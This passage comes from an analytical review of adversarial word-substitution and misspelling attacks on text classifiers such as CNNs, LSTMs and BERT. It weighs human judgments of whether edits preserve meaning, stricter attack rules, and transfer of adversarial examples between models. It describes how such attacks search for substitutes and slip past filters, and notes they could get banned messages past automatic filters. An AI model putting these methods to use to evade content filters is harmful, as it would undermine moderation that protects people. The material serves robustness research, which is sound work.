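The argument is based on a few examples, all chosen because the original word was not among the five nearest neighbours. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the argument is partly right. On six of their eight datasets, random edits reduced the character-level CNN's accuracy by a larger proportion than the word-level LSTM's, as one would expect if almost any letter change shifts a word's vector. Under the most damaging attack, however, the LSTM's accuracy fell more on all eight. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

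Models that split unfamiliar words into parts fall between word-level and character-level models. They seldom need an unknown token, but they break a misspelled "terrible" into fragments whose vectors they learned mostly from other words. Misspellings should therefore be able to confuse them too, though how much this matters depends on how well the rest of the network uses the context.

### When relying on a few words is reasonable

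When a misspelling changes a prediction, it shows a fault in the encoding, but not necessarily in the reliance on a few words. A classifier that based its prediction on "terrible" would get both versions of a review right if it could also recognise "terrbile". A human reader may also depend on that one word, but is better at recognising it.

Synonym swaps are harder to explain on this view. "Horrific" is usually in the vocabulary and has its own vector, so the encoding hasn't lost the word. If the model gives it too little negative weight, or even a positive one, the error comes from what the model learned about the word, though max pooling or a forget gate can then make that error decisive.

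If this view is right, a single swap should often change the prediction, at least in short texts. How often it does depends heavily on which swaps are allowed. Yang and colleagues found a harmful single swap for 36% of MR sentences. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's CNN on SST, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the same part of speech and no changes to function words. With one or two swaps, they flipped only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the CNN had labelled correctly. Different models and data may explain part of the gap, but the CNN's predictions always depended on its winning windows, and under these strict rules, changing one or two words in those windows rarely flipped the prediction.

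Looser rules on edits let an attacker remove the words that express the opinion. If "terrible" is a sentence's only criticism and an edit deletes it or replaces it with a milder word, a classifier that becomes less confident in "negative" is responding to a real change in what the sentence says.

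## The view that many of the edits change the text's meaning

Many of the edits in published attacks change the text's meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example from a film review that BERT had labelled positive. The review said the film-makers deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched its label to negative, and the attack counted as a success. But "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so it is hard to call the new label a mistake.

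The attack's search tends to select edits that change the meaning. Suppose a word has five permitted substitutes, four of them faithful and one that turns praise into criticism. If a classifier's confidence followed the meaning perfectly, only the unfaithful substitute would lower it, so the attack would choose that one. The more closely a classifier's confidence follows the meaning, the more the successful attacks depend on substitutes that change the meaning.

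An attack can appear to succeed even against a perfect classifier if some of the edits reverse a review's opinion. As an invented example, suppose an attacker can replace any of ten words in a short review, with five substitutes for each, and 5% of the substitutes reverse the opinion. The chance that all 50 substitutes preserve the opinion is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The attack would therefore be counted as successful on about 92% of the reviews, although the classifier would be right every time. If only 1% of the substitutes reversed the opinion, the success rate would still be about 40%.

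On this view, part of the robustness gap arises because the test permits edits that change a text's correct label. An attack success rate measures a classifier's errors only if the edits leave that label unchanged.

### How bad swaps pass the filters

A search tries too many texts for anyone to read them all, so attackers rely on automatic filters to reject edits that change the meaning. Each filter checks only a proxy for meaning, and word swaps that change the meaning can pass all of them.

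WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the right sense of "recommend" has the synonym "commend", while another sense, pushing for something, has "urge" and "advocate". Attacks usually merge these lists, so they may produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news items that BERT misclassified after PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, had altered them. Of the 26,600 swaps, about 20% used a synonym from the right sense and 75% from a wrong one. An automatic tool assigned the sense of each original word, so it may have mislabeled some swaps as wrong.

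Counter-fitted vectors are good at keeping antonyms out of a word's nearest neighbours. Chiang and Lee found none among the 30 nearest neighbours of the words that TextFooler had replaced. But on average only 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and 1.6 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were neither. Some of those would still leave the sentiment of a review unchanged, as when "camera" is swapped with "camcorder", which is only one kind of camera.

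Other attacks use a language model to propose words or to reject clumsy ones. A language model estimates how well a word fits its surroundings, and "a bad film" is as fluent as "a good film". When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's 30 best guesses for it, each list contained on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Alzantot and colleagues used a language model more cautiously, to choose the four words that best fitted the context from a word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours.

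The sentence encoder compares whole passages, and most of their words stay the same after a swap. TextFooler gives it the replaced word and seven words on either side, so up to 14 of the 15 words match. "Baffling" can pass the similarity check because the words around it still resemble the original.

A part-of-speech filter accepts "compares" for "compare" because both are verbs, so the result can be "i can't compares". Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool, on 3,115 texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack. It found 328 errors of this type, compared with 25 in the originals. Half of the texts from TextFooler and 32% of those from the genetic attack had more grammatical errors than the originals. Adding the checker to an attack removes the errors it can detect, but Chiang and Lee report that the checker misses most wrong verb endings.

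Using a stronger neural network to judge the edits doesn't necessarily help. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They measured fluency with another language model instead.

### Faithful, doubtful and reversed edits

Some edits that change a model's prediction clearly preserve the text's meaning. BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when an attack replaced "film" with "films", although the advice stayed the same. Lei and colleagues print a long, affectionate review of a dog groomer that an LSTM labelled positive with 100% confidence. After an attack paraphrased the sentence about prices, the LSTM labelled the review negative with 100% confidence, although the new sentence still calls the place cheap.

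In other cases, it is unclear whether the edit changes the meaning. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, show what four attacks did to a sentence that begins "A good film with a solid pedigree". Their own attack changed one word, making it "a harmless film", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is faint praise or mild criticism. TextFooler changed five words and obviously damaged the sentence, which now contains an irrelevant "newsweek", but "a better film with a stable pedigree" is still praise.

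Zhao and colleagues designed their attack to change as few words as possible, expecting smaller edits to preserve more of the meaning. On MR sentences, it changed 9.6% of the words, compared with 18.7% for TextFooler, with almost the same success rate. But a short sentence may express its opinion in one word, and a search for the single most damaging swap is likely to find that word. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether the original label still applies.

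Changing "riveting" to "baffling" clearly reverses the text's meaning. Papernot and colleagues also clearly reversed a complaint's meaning by inserting "Excellent", at least for a reader who judges by that word.

### How readers rate the edits

*Elephant in the Room* tests six attacks on three sentiment models: a bidirectional LSTM, the same network with an attention layer that gives some words more weight, and a CNN. To compare the attacks fairly, Xu and colleagues adjusted each one until it lowered accuracy to about the same level, then measured the quality of the altered texts. Attacks that moved the word vectors along the gradient and took the nearest real words produced the worst texts. One of them cut the attention network's accuracy on short Yelp reviews to 72.7%, and its texts scored 2.7 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. TextFooler's texts scored 88.5 at about the same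 accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to judge texts from the three best attacks on the attention network. For each attack and level of damage, they sampled 25 texts whose label had changed from positive to negative and 25 whose label had changed the other way. The workers saw only the edited text and labelled it positive, negative or "cannot tell". They often disagreed with the original label, especially for short Yelp reviews with a clear opinion. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

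The conclusion fits the design of some of these attacks. They took their substitutes from ordinary GloVe vectors, which don't keep antonyms apart. TextFooler used counter-fitted vectors and did best overall. The study can't establish how the damage grows with the strength of an attack, because a sample of 50 texts has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. For two of the three attacks, the original sentiment survived more often in the stronger version.

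Morris and colleagues showed judges the original and the edited passage and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. On this scale, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack on an LSTM averaged 2.70. This question is more demanding than asking only whether the passages are similar, because people may call two long passages similar when nearly all the words are the same.

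In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate 100 single-word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT. The workers saw each swap in a short fragment of text, with the changed word highlighted, and rated how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 means "somewhat agree".

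| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold (0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack), yet its swaps got the lowest ratings. A high score from the sentence encoder is therefore not enough to show that an edit preserves the text's meaning.

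To estimate how many whole attacks preserve meaning, Hauser and colleagues treated the swaps in a text as independent. If a swap is acceptable with probability q, all i swaps in a text are acceptable with probability qⁱ. Averaging over the number of swaps gives

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that make i swaps. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the probability is 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. The overall result is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, and this is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks change the meaning.

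The ratings are stronger evidence than the 96% figure, which assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but think the assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, since a reader who sees several changes at once is likely to be stricter. The assumption also creates a bias in the other direction, because acceptable swaps probably cluster in texts that contain many words with good synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of the texts would contain only acceptable swaps and the rest none, so 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 4%. With 100 rated swaps, q could also plausibly lie anywhere between 16% and 32%.

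The calculation also requires every swap to preserve the meaning of its fragment. This is much stricter than requiring the original label to still fit the whole text, which is enough to make a changed prediction wrong. Replacing "camera" with "camcorder" might change the fragment's meaning, but it wouldn't change the correct label.

Word counts can't show which swaps change the text's meaning. Hauser and colleagues found that the attacks often insert words that are relatively more common in the training texts of another class, as the theory of accidental links predicts. But "baffling" would also be more common in negative reviews, because reviewers use it to criticise.

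### What the attackers' own tests can support

Papers that propose attacks have usually reported much better results. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the labels that people assign. Alzantot and colleagues' user study of 100 edited reviews found 92.3% agreement with the original labels.

That study is large enough to show that most of the reviews kept their labels. The twenty volunteers' answers about the same review aren't independent, so the effective sample is closer to 100 than to 2,000. If 92 of the 100 reviews kept their label, the true share would probably lie between about 85% and 96%. Ordinary disagreement could account for some of the answers that didn't match the label, because people sometimes misjudge unedited reviews too.

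The volunteers also compared each edited review with its original on a scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the midpoint. This agrees reasonably well with the low rating that Morris and colleagues' judges, who also read IMDB reviews, gave the same attack. The two studies are compatible if a text can keep its label without keeping its full meaning. A long review usually states its opinion several times, and readers can still recognise that opinion after 15% of the words have changed.

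Lei and colleagues had five readers label 60 texts, half of them edited, and took a majority vote on each. The majority label was correct for 100% of the edited Yelp reviews, 80% of the edited emails and 50% of the edited news items. If the 30 edited texts were split evenly among the three tasks, each percentage is based on ten texts. Ten correct out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and five out of ten with anything from 19% to 81%.

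The news result is also hard to interpret. The task was to tell fake news from real news, which readers may be unable to do from the text alone, so a score no better than guessing doesn't show that the edits changed the meaning. The study supports the claim that readers could still recognise the opinion in most of the edited Yelp reviews, but not the general claim that this type of attack preserves meaning.

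Edits that only add grammatical mistakes seem to preserve the meaning of short texts better. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two of its authors labelled 100 sentences from SST-2 before and after a search inserted errors that mislead BERT. Each gave both versions the same label in 88% of cases. The labellers were not independent, and the true rate could be between about 80% and 94%. Still, a classifier that changes its label for all of these sentences must be wrong about most of them.

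### Noticing an edit and being misled by it

The largest of the human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, some original and some edited by nine attacks on three datasets. Participants recognised 60.3% of the edited texts as computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the exact words changed. The study concludes that existing attacks are not effective in practice where people read the texts.

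Morris and colleagues ran a similar test on MR sentences. Their judges correctly told edited texts from real ones 69.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

How noticeable an edit is does not determine whether the classifier is wrong. TextFooler's sentence about a "better film" that mentions "newsweek" would make almost anyone suspicious, but it is still favourable, so a negative label is an error. "A harmless film" looks entirely natural, but a change of label might be justified. A test of naturalness would reject the first edit and accept the second, even though the first is the clearer example of a classifier error.

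How much it matters that an edit goes unnoticed depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who plants fake reviews needs them to look genuine, but an attacker trying to get a banned message past an automatic filter may not care whether the recipients notice the edits, as long as they understand the message. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

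Readers notice a misspelling such as "terrbile" at once but still know what it means. Ebrahimi and colleagues' letter flips fooled the network but hardly affected people. Changing a single letter occasionally turns one word into another, such as "not" into "now", but this is rare enough for an attacker to check. Changes in meaning therefore explain little of the damage from light misspelling, though they are a more plausible explanation when an attack garbles thirty words in a short news item.

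The results of random word swaps are also hard to explain on this view, at least for long reviews. The random versions in Yang and colleagues' experiment had about ten times as many swaps as the successful attacks, so they must usually have damaged the text more, yet BERT still labelled most of them correctly. General loss of meaning therefore can't explain the changed predictions. If the attacks succeed only by changing the meaning, their few swaps must fall on the words that express the opinion and reverse it, which is much easier in a sentence than in a 215-word review.

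Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by fixing the permitted swaps before they attack a model, as some work on certified robustness does. People can then check a finite list of word pairs, and an attack can't move further from the original text with each step. The list may still contain bad pairs, and an attack will tend to find them. But critics can identify and remove those pairs, whereas a similarity threshold permits an enormous number of texts that nobody has inspected.

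### How much of the gap remains under strict rules

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until their judges agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum between the original and edited passages to 0.98, and rejected edits in which LanguageTool found new errors. Hauser and colleagues used somewhat looser thresholds, 0.8 for words and 0.9 for passages, and always compared the edited text with the original. The table gives TextFooler's success rates against BERT.

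| Texts | Study | Original rules | Strict rules | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Morris and colleagues | 85.0% | 13.9% | 16% |
| Yelp reviews | Morris and colleagues | 93.2% | 5.3% | 6% |
| MR sentences | Morris and colleagues | 86.6% | 10.6% | 12% |
| Yelp reviews | Hauser and colleagues | 90.5% | 11.1% | 12% |
| AG News items | Hauser and colleagues | 85.0% | 7.5% | 9% |

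Much of the fall in the success rate comes from comparing each edited version with the original text, which stops the edits from drifting further and further from it. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, this change alone, with neither threshold raised, cut the success rate to 49.2% on Yelp and 25.0% on AG News.

Loose rules have also made new attacks look better than old ones. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because TextFooler accepted worse substitutes. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both searches, the genetic search succeeded more often. Under TextFooler's rules, it succeeded on 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%.

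The strict figures probably understate the number of real errors. Hauser and colleagues point out that a similarity threshold of 0.9 removes many faithful swaps along with the bad ones. Removing faithful swaps also weakens an attack, because fewer swaps are left to combine. In the earlier example of a sentence with 16 neutral words, an attacker with five perfect synonyms per word nearly always succeeded, while an attacker with only one per word almost never did.

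Results from removing the filters one at a time suggest that this matters in practice. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the limit on word similarity, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. It rose to 45.0% without the limit on passage similarity and to 15.0% without the grammar checker. The limit on word similarity, which shortens the lists of candidates most directly, therefore does the most to stop the attack. The experiment doesn't show how much of that effect comes from removing bad words and how much from leaving the search with few words of any kind.

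The strict figures still include some edits that change the text's meaning, since the average ratings were only 3.94 to 4.18 out of 5. A stronger search doesn't seem to find many more errors. On MR, the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's search and gained only 1.4 percentage points.

Under strict rules, attacks on BERT succeed roughly 5% to 15% of the time. On Yelp, where BERT's clean accuracy is 97.3%, Hauser and colleagues' figures correspond to a robustness gap of about 11 points instead of 88. Most of those 11 points should be real errors, because few readers would object to the edits that cause them.

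If an edit only has to preserve the correct label, much more of the accuracy gap on long reviews consists of model errors. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that had a clean accuracy of 90%, and their success rate of 97% implies a gap of about 87 points. If about 92% of the edited reviews kept their original sentiment, around 80 of those points are errors. The share is probably lower for single sentences, where one substitute can reverse the whole opinion, but the samples are too small to estimate how much lower.

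Neither strict test included the feedforward, convolutional or recurrent models. Yang and colleagues found a bidirectional LSTM less robust than BERT, so more of its gap might remain after the same filters are applied. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack had a low success rate against Kim's CNN, which suggests that strict rules can make an older network harder to fool too, but the attack changed at most two words.

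## Whether feedforward, convolutional and recurrent models differ

Researchers can test these explanations by training different networks on the same texts and attacking each one. If accidental links between words and labels cause most of the errors, a bag-of-words model, a CNN and an LSTM should all learn those links and be about equally vulnerable, and an edit that causes an error in one should usually cause an error in the others. If the errors come from max pooling, gates or how words are encoded, some designs should be more vulnerable than others on every dataset, and an edit made for one design should often fail against another.

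Strong transfer between designs wouldn't prove that the data are at fault. Goodfellow and colleagues expected transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Edits that reverse a review's opinion should transfer best, since every competent classifier ought to change its label.

### Four classifiers under one attack

Kuleshov and colleagues ran the same search against Naive Bayes, an LSTM with 512 units, Kim's CNN with three-word windows, and a nine-layer character-level CNN. The texts were Yelp reviews, news articles labelled real or fake, and emails labelled spam or legitimate. The search replaced about 10% of the words on average. As a control, they edited texts at random. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

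| Texts | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, unedited | 88.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Yelp, random edits | 86.8% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| Yelp, attacked | 44.5% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 49.8% |
| Fake news, unedited | 90.7% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Fake news, random edits | 84.0% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Fake news, attacked | 51.0% | 30.0% | 79.6% | 11.0% |
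| Spam, unedited | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.7% | – |
| Spam, random edits | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | – |
| Spam, attacked | 15.1% | 39.8% | 64.5% | – |

No classifier keeps the same rank across the datasets. The LSTM and the word CNN are almost equally weak on Yelp but 50 points apart on fake news. The character CNN does best on Yelp and worst on fake news, where it is 69 points below the word CNN. Naive Bayes beats the LSTM on two tasks and comes last on the third.

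Random edits did little damage to any of the models. The largest loss in accuracy was 6.7 points, for Naive Bayes on fake news. Accuracy rose slightly in a few cells, so differences of about a point in this table are not meaningful.

Part of the robustness ranking also depends on the measure. After the attack on Yelp, the character CNN is 5 points more accurate than Naive Bayes, but it started 7 points higher, so its robustness gap is slightly larger (45.1 points against 43.5). The attack success rates are nearly the same, at 48% and 49%.

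The search settings matter more than any of these differences between models. In a separate test of search methods, Kuleshov and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.9% for an LSTM on Yelp, compared with 33.2% in the table. This 27-point drop is larger than the gap between any two architectures on Yelp. The four models faced the same attack, but a stronger version of it might have ranked them differently.

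### The CNN against the LSTM

Lei and colleagues compared two similar word-level networks on the same three tasks, using two attacks. One attack swapped up to half of the words and made no other changes. The other first paraphrased whole sentences, then swapped up to 20% of the words. Both attacks used the same list of substitute words.

| Texts | Unedited, CNN / LSTM | Word swaps, CNN / LSTM | Sentences and words, CNN / LSTM |
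|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.6% / 96.4% | 41.2% / 29.2% | 23.1% / 30.0% |
| Fake news | 93.1% / 93.3% | 70.5% / 22.8% | 35.4% / 16.5% |
| Spam | 99.1% / 99.7% | 63.5% / 37.6% | 48.6% / 31.1% |

On Yelp, the CNN is 12 points ahead of the LSTM under word swaps but 7 points behind under the combined attack. The dropout noise may explain part of this reversal, because it hinders a search that changes one word at a time. Lei and colleagues noticed that their own method gained most against the CNN, so the CNN may look more robust under word swaps than it is.

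The same table in their paper includes earlier published results for the word-swap attack. The spam figures match those of Kuleshov and colleagues exactly, but the Yelp figures are 39.0% for the CNN and 24.0% for the LSTM, a difference of 15 points. In the 2021 results, the two models differ by about 1 point.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) avoids the dropout problem by using ready-made models from the TextAttack library. It runs three attacks on a word-level CNN, a word-level LSTM and BERT. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT's suggestions. A2T uses the gradient to choose which words to replace and takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. GAversary, the paper's own method, is a genetic search for words that fit the four words on either side. The table shows accuracy.

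| Texts and attack | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, unedited | 76.8% | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| MR, BAE | 27.6% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| MR, A2T | 44.3% | 38.6% | 59.8% |
| MR, GAversary | 5.8% | 7.0% | 19.5% |
| AG News, unedited | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.1% |
| AG News, BAE | 73.9% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, A2T | 82.2% | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| AG News, GAversary | 56.9% | 62.1% | 73.2% |

BERT does best in every row. On both datasets, the CNN does better than the LSTM under BAE and A2T and worse under GAversary. Most of the gaps on MR are small enough to be due to chance, because its test set has only about 1,000 sentences. On AG News, the CNN leads by 4.7 points under A2T and trails by 5.2 under GAversary. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, because the test set has 7,600 items. The two networks also have the same clean accuracy on AG News, so that can't explain the reversal.

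GAversary does not limit changes in a word's meaning or part of speech, and it changed about a fifth of the words in MR sentences. In one sentence it turned "naturally dramatic" into "naturally whopping", and in another it replaced "the" with "per". No human readers checked whether the edited texts kept their labels. The models' low accuracies under this attack are therefore a poor estimate of how often each network makes a real mistake, though the attack followed the same rules for all three.

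### Changing only the middle of the network

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues came closer to changing only the architecture in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). Their three IMDB sentiment classifiers all start from the same GloVe vectors, adjust them with a learned layer, and average over the positions in the text before the final layers. The feedforward bag-of-words model averages the word vectors directly, while the other two first run a convolution or a bidirectional LSTM over them.

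The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues then attacked 1,000 reviews. It used similar rules for substitutes but could replace any number of words. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions. Accuracy under attack was 9.6% for the bag-of-words model, 7.9% for the CNN and 6.9% for the LSTM.

The bag-of-words model has no windows or gates and doesn't use word order, but it was about as easy to fool as the other two. In one review, changing "I've finally found a movie worse than" to "I've finally discovered a movie worse than" switched the CNN's prediction from negative to positive. This CNN averages all its windows instead of using max pooling, so a single highest-scoring window can't have caused the error.

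The result is less informative about which architecture is safest, because an attack that succeeds on more than nine reviews in ten leaves little room for differences between the models to appear. The CNN and the LSTM differ by 10 reviews out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. A tighter limit on the number of swaps might have revealed differences among the three models, as it does between short and long texts.

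### What else varies between the models

Comparisons by Kuleshov, Lei, Jia, Singh and their colleagues give 16 pairs of accuracies under attack for a word-level CNN and an LSTM, and the CNN is ahead in 13. Its lead is fairly consistent, but most of the difference comes from the fake-news and spam tasks, where the CNN leads by 17 to 50 points in all six pairs. On reviews, it never leads by more than 12 points and trails in two pairs.

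The six large gaps are also not independent findings, because two groups used the same kinds of data and nearly the same pair of networks. The CNN might keep its label on a long article because one distinctive phrase, such as the name of a news agency, has no substitute on the attacker's list and so still supplies the highest values in max pooling. Neither group tested this explanation, and the character CNN, which also uses convolution and pooling, had the lowest accuracy of all on fake news.

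The small training set may explain some of that low figure. The fake-news collection used by Lei and colleagues has only 5,336 training articles, compared with 560,000 reviews for Yelp. A nine-layer network that has to learn spelling as well as the task can easily fit accidental details in so few articles. Fitting those details wouldn't lower the network's 93.4% clean accuracy if the test articles came from the same websites and contained the same details.

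The models also start with different information about words. Naive Bayes has no word vectors, the word-level networks of Kuleshov and colleagues start with vectors trained on a large body of other text, and their character CNN learns everything from the labelled texts. A network whose vectors already place two synonyms close together has less to learn about them. If its predictions change less than another network's when one synonym replaces the other, the reason may be the vectors rather than the architecture.

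The choice of substitute words also affects some networks more than others. When many of the substitutes are rare, an attack partly tests how word-level models handle unknown words, a problem that character models don't have.

Finally, each of these studies reports one figure per model, from a single training run. The A2T and GAversary gaps on AG News are too large to come from the choice of test items, but retraining the CNN and LSTM from different random starting weights might have produced different gaps. These results therefore can't separate the effect of architecture from random variation between training runs.

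### How many edits transfer on Yelp

Testing whether attacks transfer between models gives more detail, because two networks can have the same accuracy under attack and still fail on different edits. Kuleshov and colleagues ran the Yelp texts from each attack through the other classifiers. Each row of the table shows the accuracy of all four classifiers on one set of texts.

| Texts made against | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
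|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 88.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 44.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 81.1% | 33.2% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Word CNN | 78.2% | 82.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| Character CNN | 81.9% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 49.8% |

Texts edited to fool the LSTM lower its accuracy to 33.2%, while the word CNN's accuracy on the same texts is 85.2%. The CNN's accuracy after random edits is 94.7%, so the edits aimed at the LSTM also harm the CNN, but much less.

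The figures appear to cover all the texts, including those on which the attack failed, so they make transfer look weaker than a count of only the successful examples would. The attack flipped the LSTM's label on about 61.5% of the reviews, and the CNN's error rate rose by 9.0 percentage points. If all the additional errors were on reviews where the LSTM's label flipped, about 15% of the successful examples caused new CNN errors. Even if all the CNN's errors, including those it made without the attack, were on these reviews, it would have misclassified only 24% of them.

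Texts edited to fool Naive Bayes transferred best. The LSTM lost 13.9 points on them and the word CNN lost 14.3. Naive Bayes consists entirely of word counts, so the edits that fool it exploit uneven counts, and they also do some damage to networks trained on the same reviews. The theory of accidental links predicts this, although attacking the networks directly can do much more damage. Some of the Naive Bayes texts' advantage may come from their having more edits, because Naive Bayes was harder to flip than either word-level network, and a search that fails keeps editing until it reaches its limit.

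### Sixty-three models and one difference at a time

The most systematic study of transfer between text classifiers is *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues. They trained 63 models, including LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs of different depths, as well as three models from the BERT family. The LSTMs and CNNs took words, characters or the output of ELMo as input. ELMo is a pretrained network that builds word vectors from both letters and context. The word-level models started from random vectors or from pretrained GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors.

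For each model, Yuan and colleagues took 500 adversarial examples that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled each of the other models. They used two attacks, PWWS, which searches greedily, and a genetic search. Both replace words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. The table gives the average rates for the older architectures on AG News under PWWS.

| Made against | Fooled an LSTM | Fooled a bidirectional LSTM | Fooled a CNN |
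|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% |

Examples transfer better within an architecture than between architectures, but the difference is only about 10 points. The 44.8% rate for pairs of LSTMs also includes pairs that differ in tokenisation, word vectors or depth, so it is not the rate for two LSTMs that differ only in their random starting weights.

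The full matrix of model pairs allows a closer comparison. One row starts from a CNN with a single layer and fastText vectors.

| Second model | Share of examples that also fooled it |
|---|---|
| Same design, new random start | 69% |
| One-layer CNN with other starting vectors | 58% to 65% |
| Deeper CNN with fastText vectors | 48% to 51% |
| One-layer bidirectional LSTM with fastText vectors | 36% |
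| One-layer CNN that reads characters | 20% |

With 500 examples per pair, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples. The bidirectional LSTM in the table is fairly hard to fool. Examples made against a retrained copy of it succeed only 53% of the time, so changing the architecture lowers transfer to this model from 53% to 36%, not from 69%.

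Yuan and colleagues corrected for this in their overall ranking. For each target model, they first measured the transfer rate from a retrained copy of that model. They then measured how far below this the rate fell for models that differed from the target in one respect. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, genetic |
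|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, which is rare in this field, but the sizes of the shortfalls differ. Under the genetic search, they are between 4 and 11 times smaller, and a difference in architecture accounts for a loss of only about 2 points. Architecture therefore matters for transfer under both attacks, but whether it matters a lot depends on the attack.

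### Why tokenisation matters most

The study's analysis of a single headline suggests why tokenisation has this effect. The headline begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", and most of the models rely mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Yuan and colleagues replaced "Storage" with eight WordNet synonyms and measured how much each one lowered the log-probability that the single-layer models gave the correct label.

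In each of the 12 word-level models, five of the eight synonyms, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", lowered the score by exactly the same amount. Those five words are probably missing from the vocabulary, so each model gives them all the same "unknown" vector. Swapping in a rare synonym can therefore affect a word-level model in much the same way as deleting the original word. Word-level models share this weakness whatever layers follow the word vectors, but character-level models don't have it and gave the five words different scores.

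Encoding explains which models share an error better than it explains the size of the error. The most damaging substitute for most word-level models was "depot", which is in their vocabulary. It lowered the log-probability by 6.38 in one of the 12 models and by 0.00 in two others, although they had trained on the same news items and received the same tokens.

### How much two copies of a network share

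Retrained copies of a model don't share all their errors, and training data alone can't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of models with identical settings. In five of these pairs, three of bidirectional LSTMs and two of CNNs, between 53% and 69% of the adversarial examples transferred. The copies had the same data, encoding and architecture, so the failure of the rest to transfer must depend on something that varies between training runs, such as the random starting weights.

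Two copies of a network can have nearly the same weakness even if only about half of the adversarial examples made for one also fool the other. An attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples lie only just beyond the first model's boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both copies give the correct label a margin of 2.0, and an attack takes the first copy's margin to −0.2. If the swaps have the same effect on the second copy, apart from a little random variation, its margin will also end up around −0.2, and the example will transfer a bit more than half the time.

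If only half of the edits' effect carries over, the second copy's margin ends up around 0.9, and the edited text usually fails to change its prediction. This is likely when many of the chosen swaps depend on quirks of the first copy. Transfer rates of 53% to 69% therefore suggest that most of the effect carries over. The rates may be slightly inflated, because they include any texts that the second copy would have labelled wrongly without the edits.

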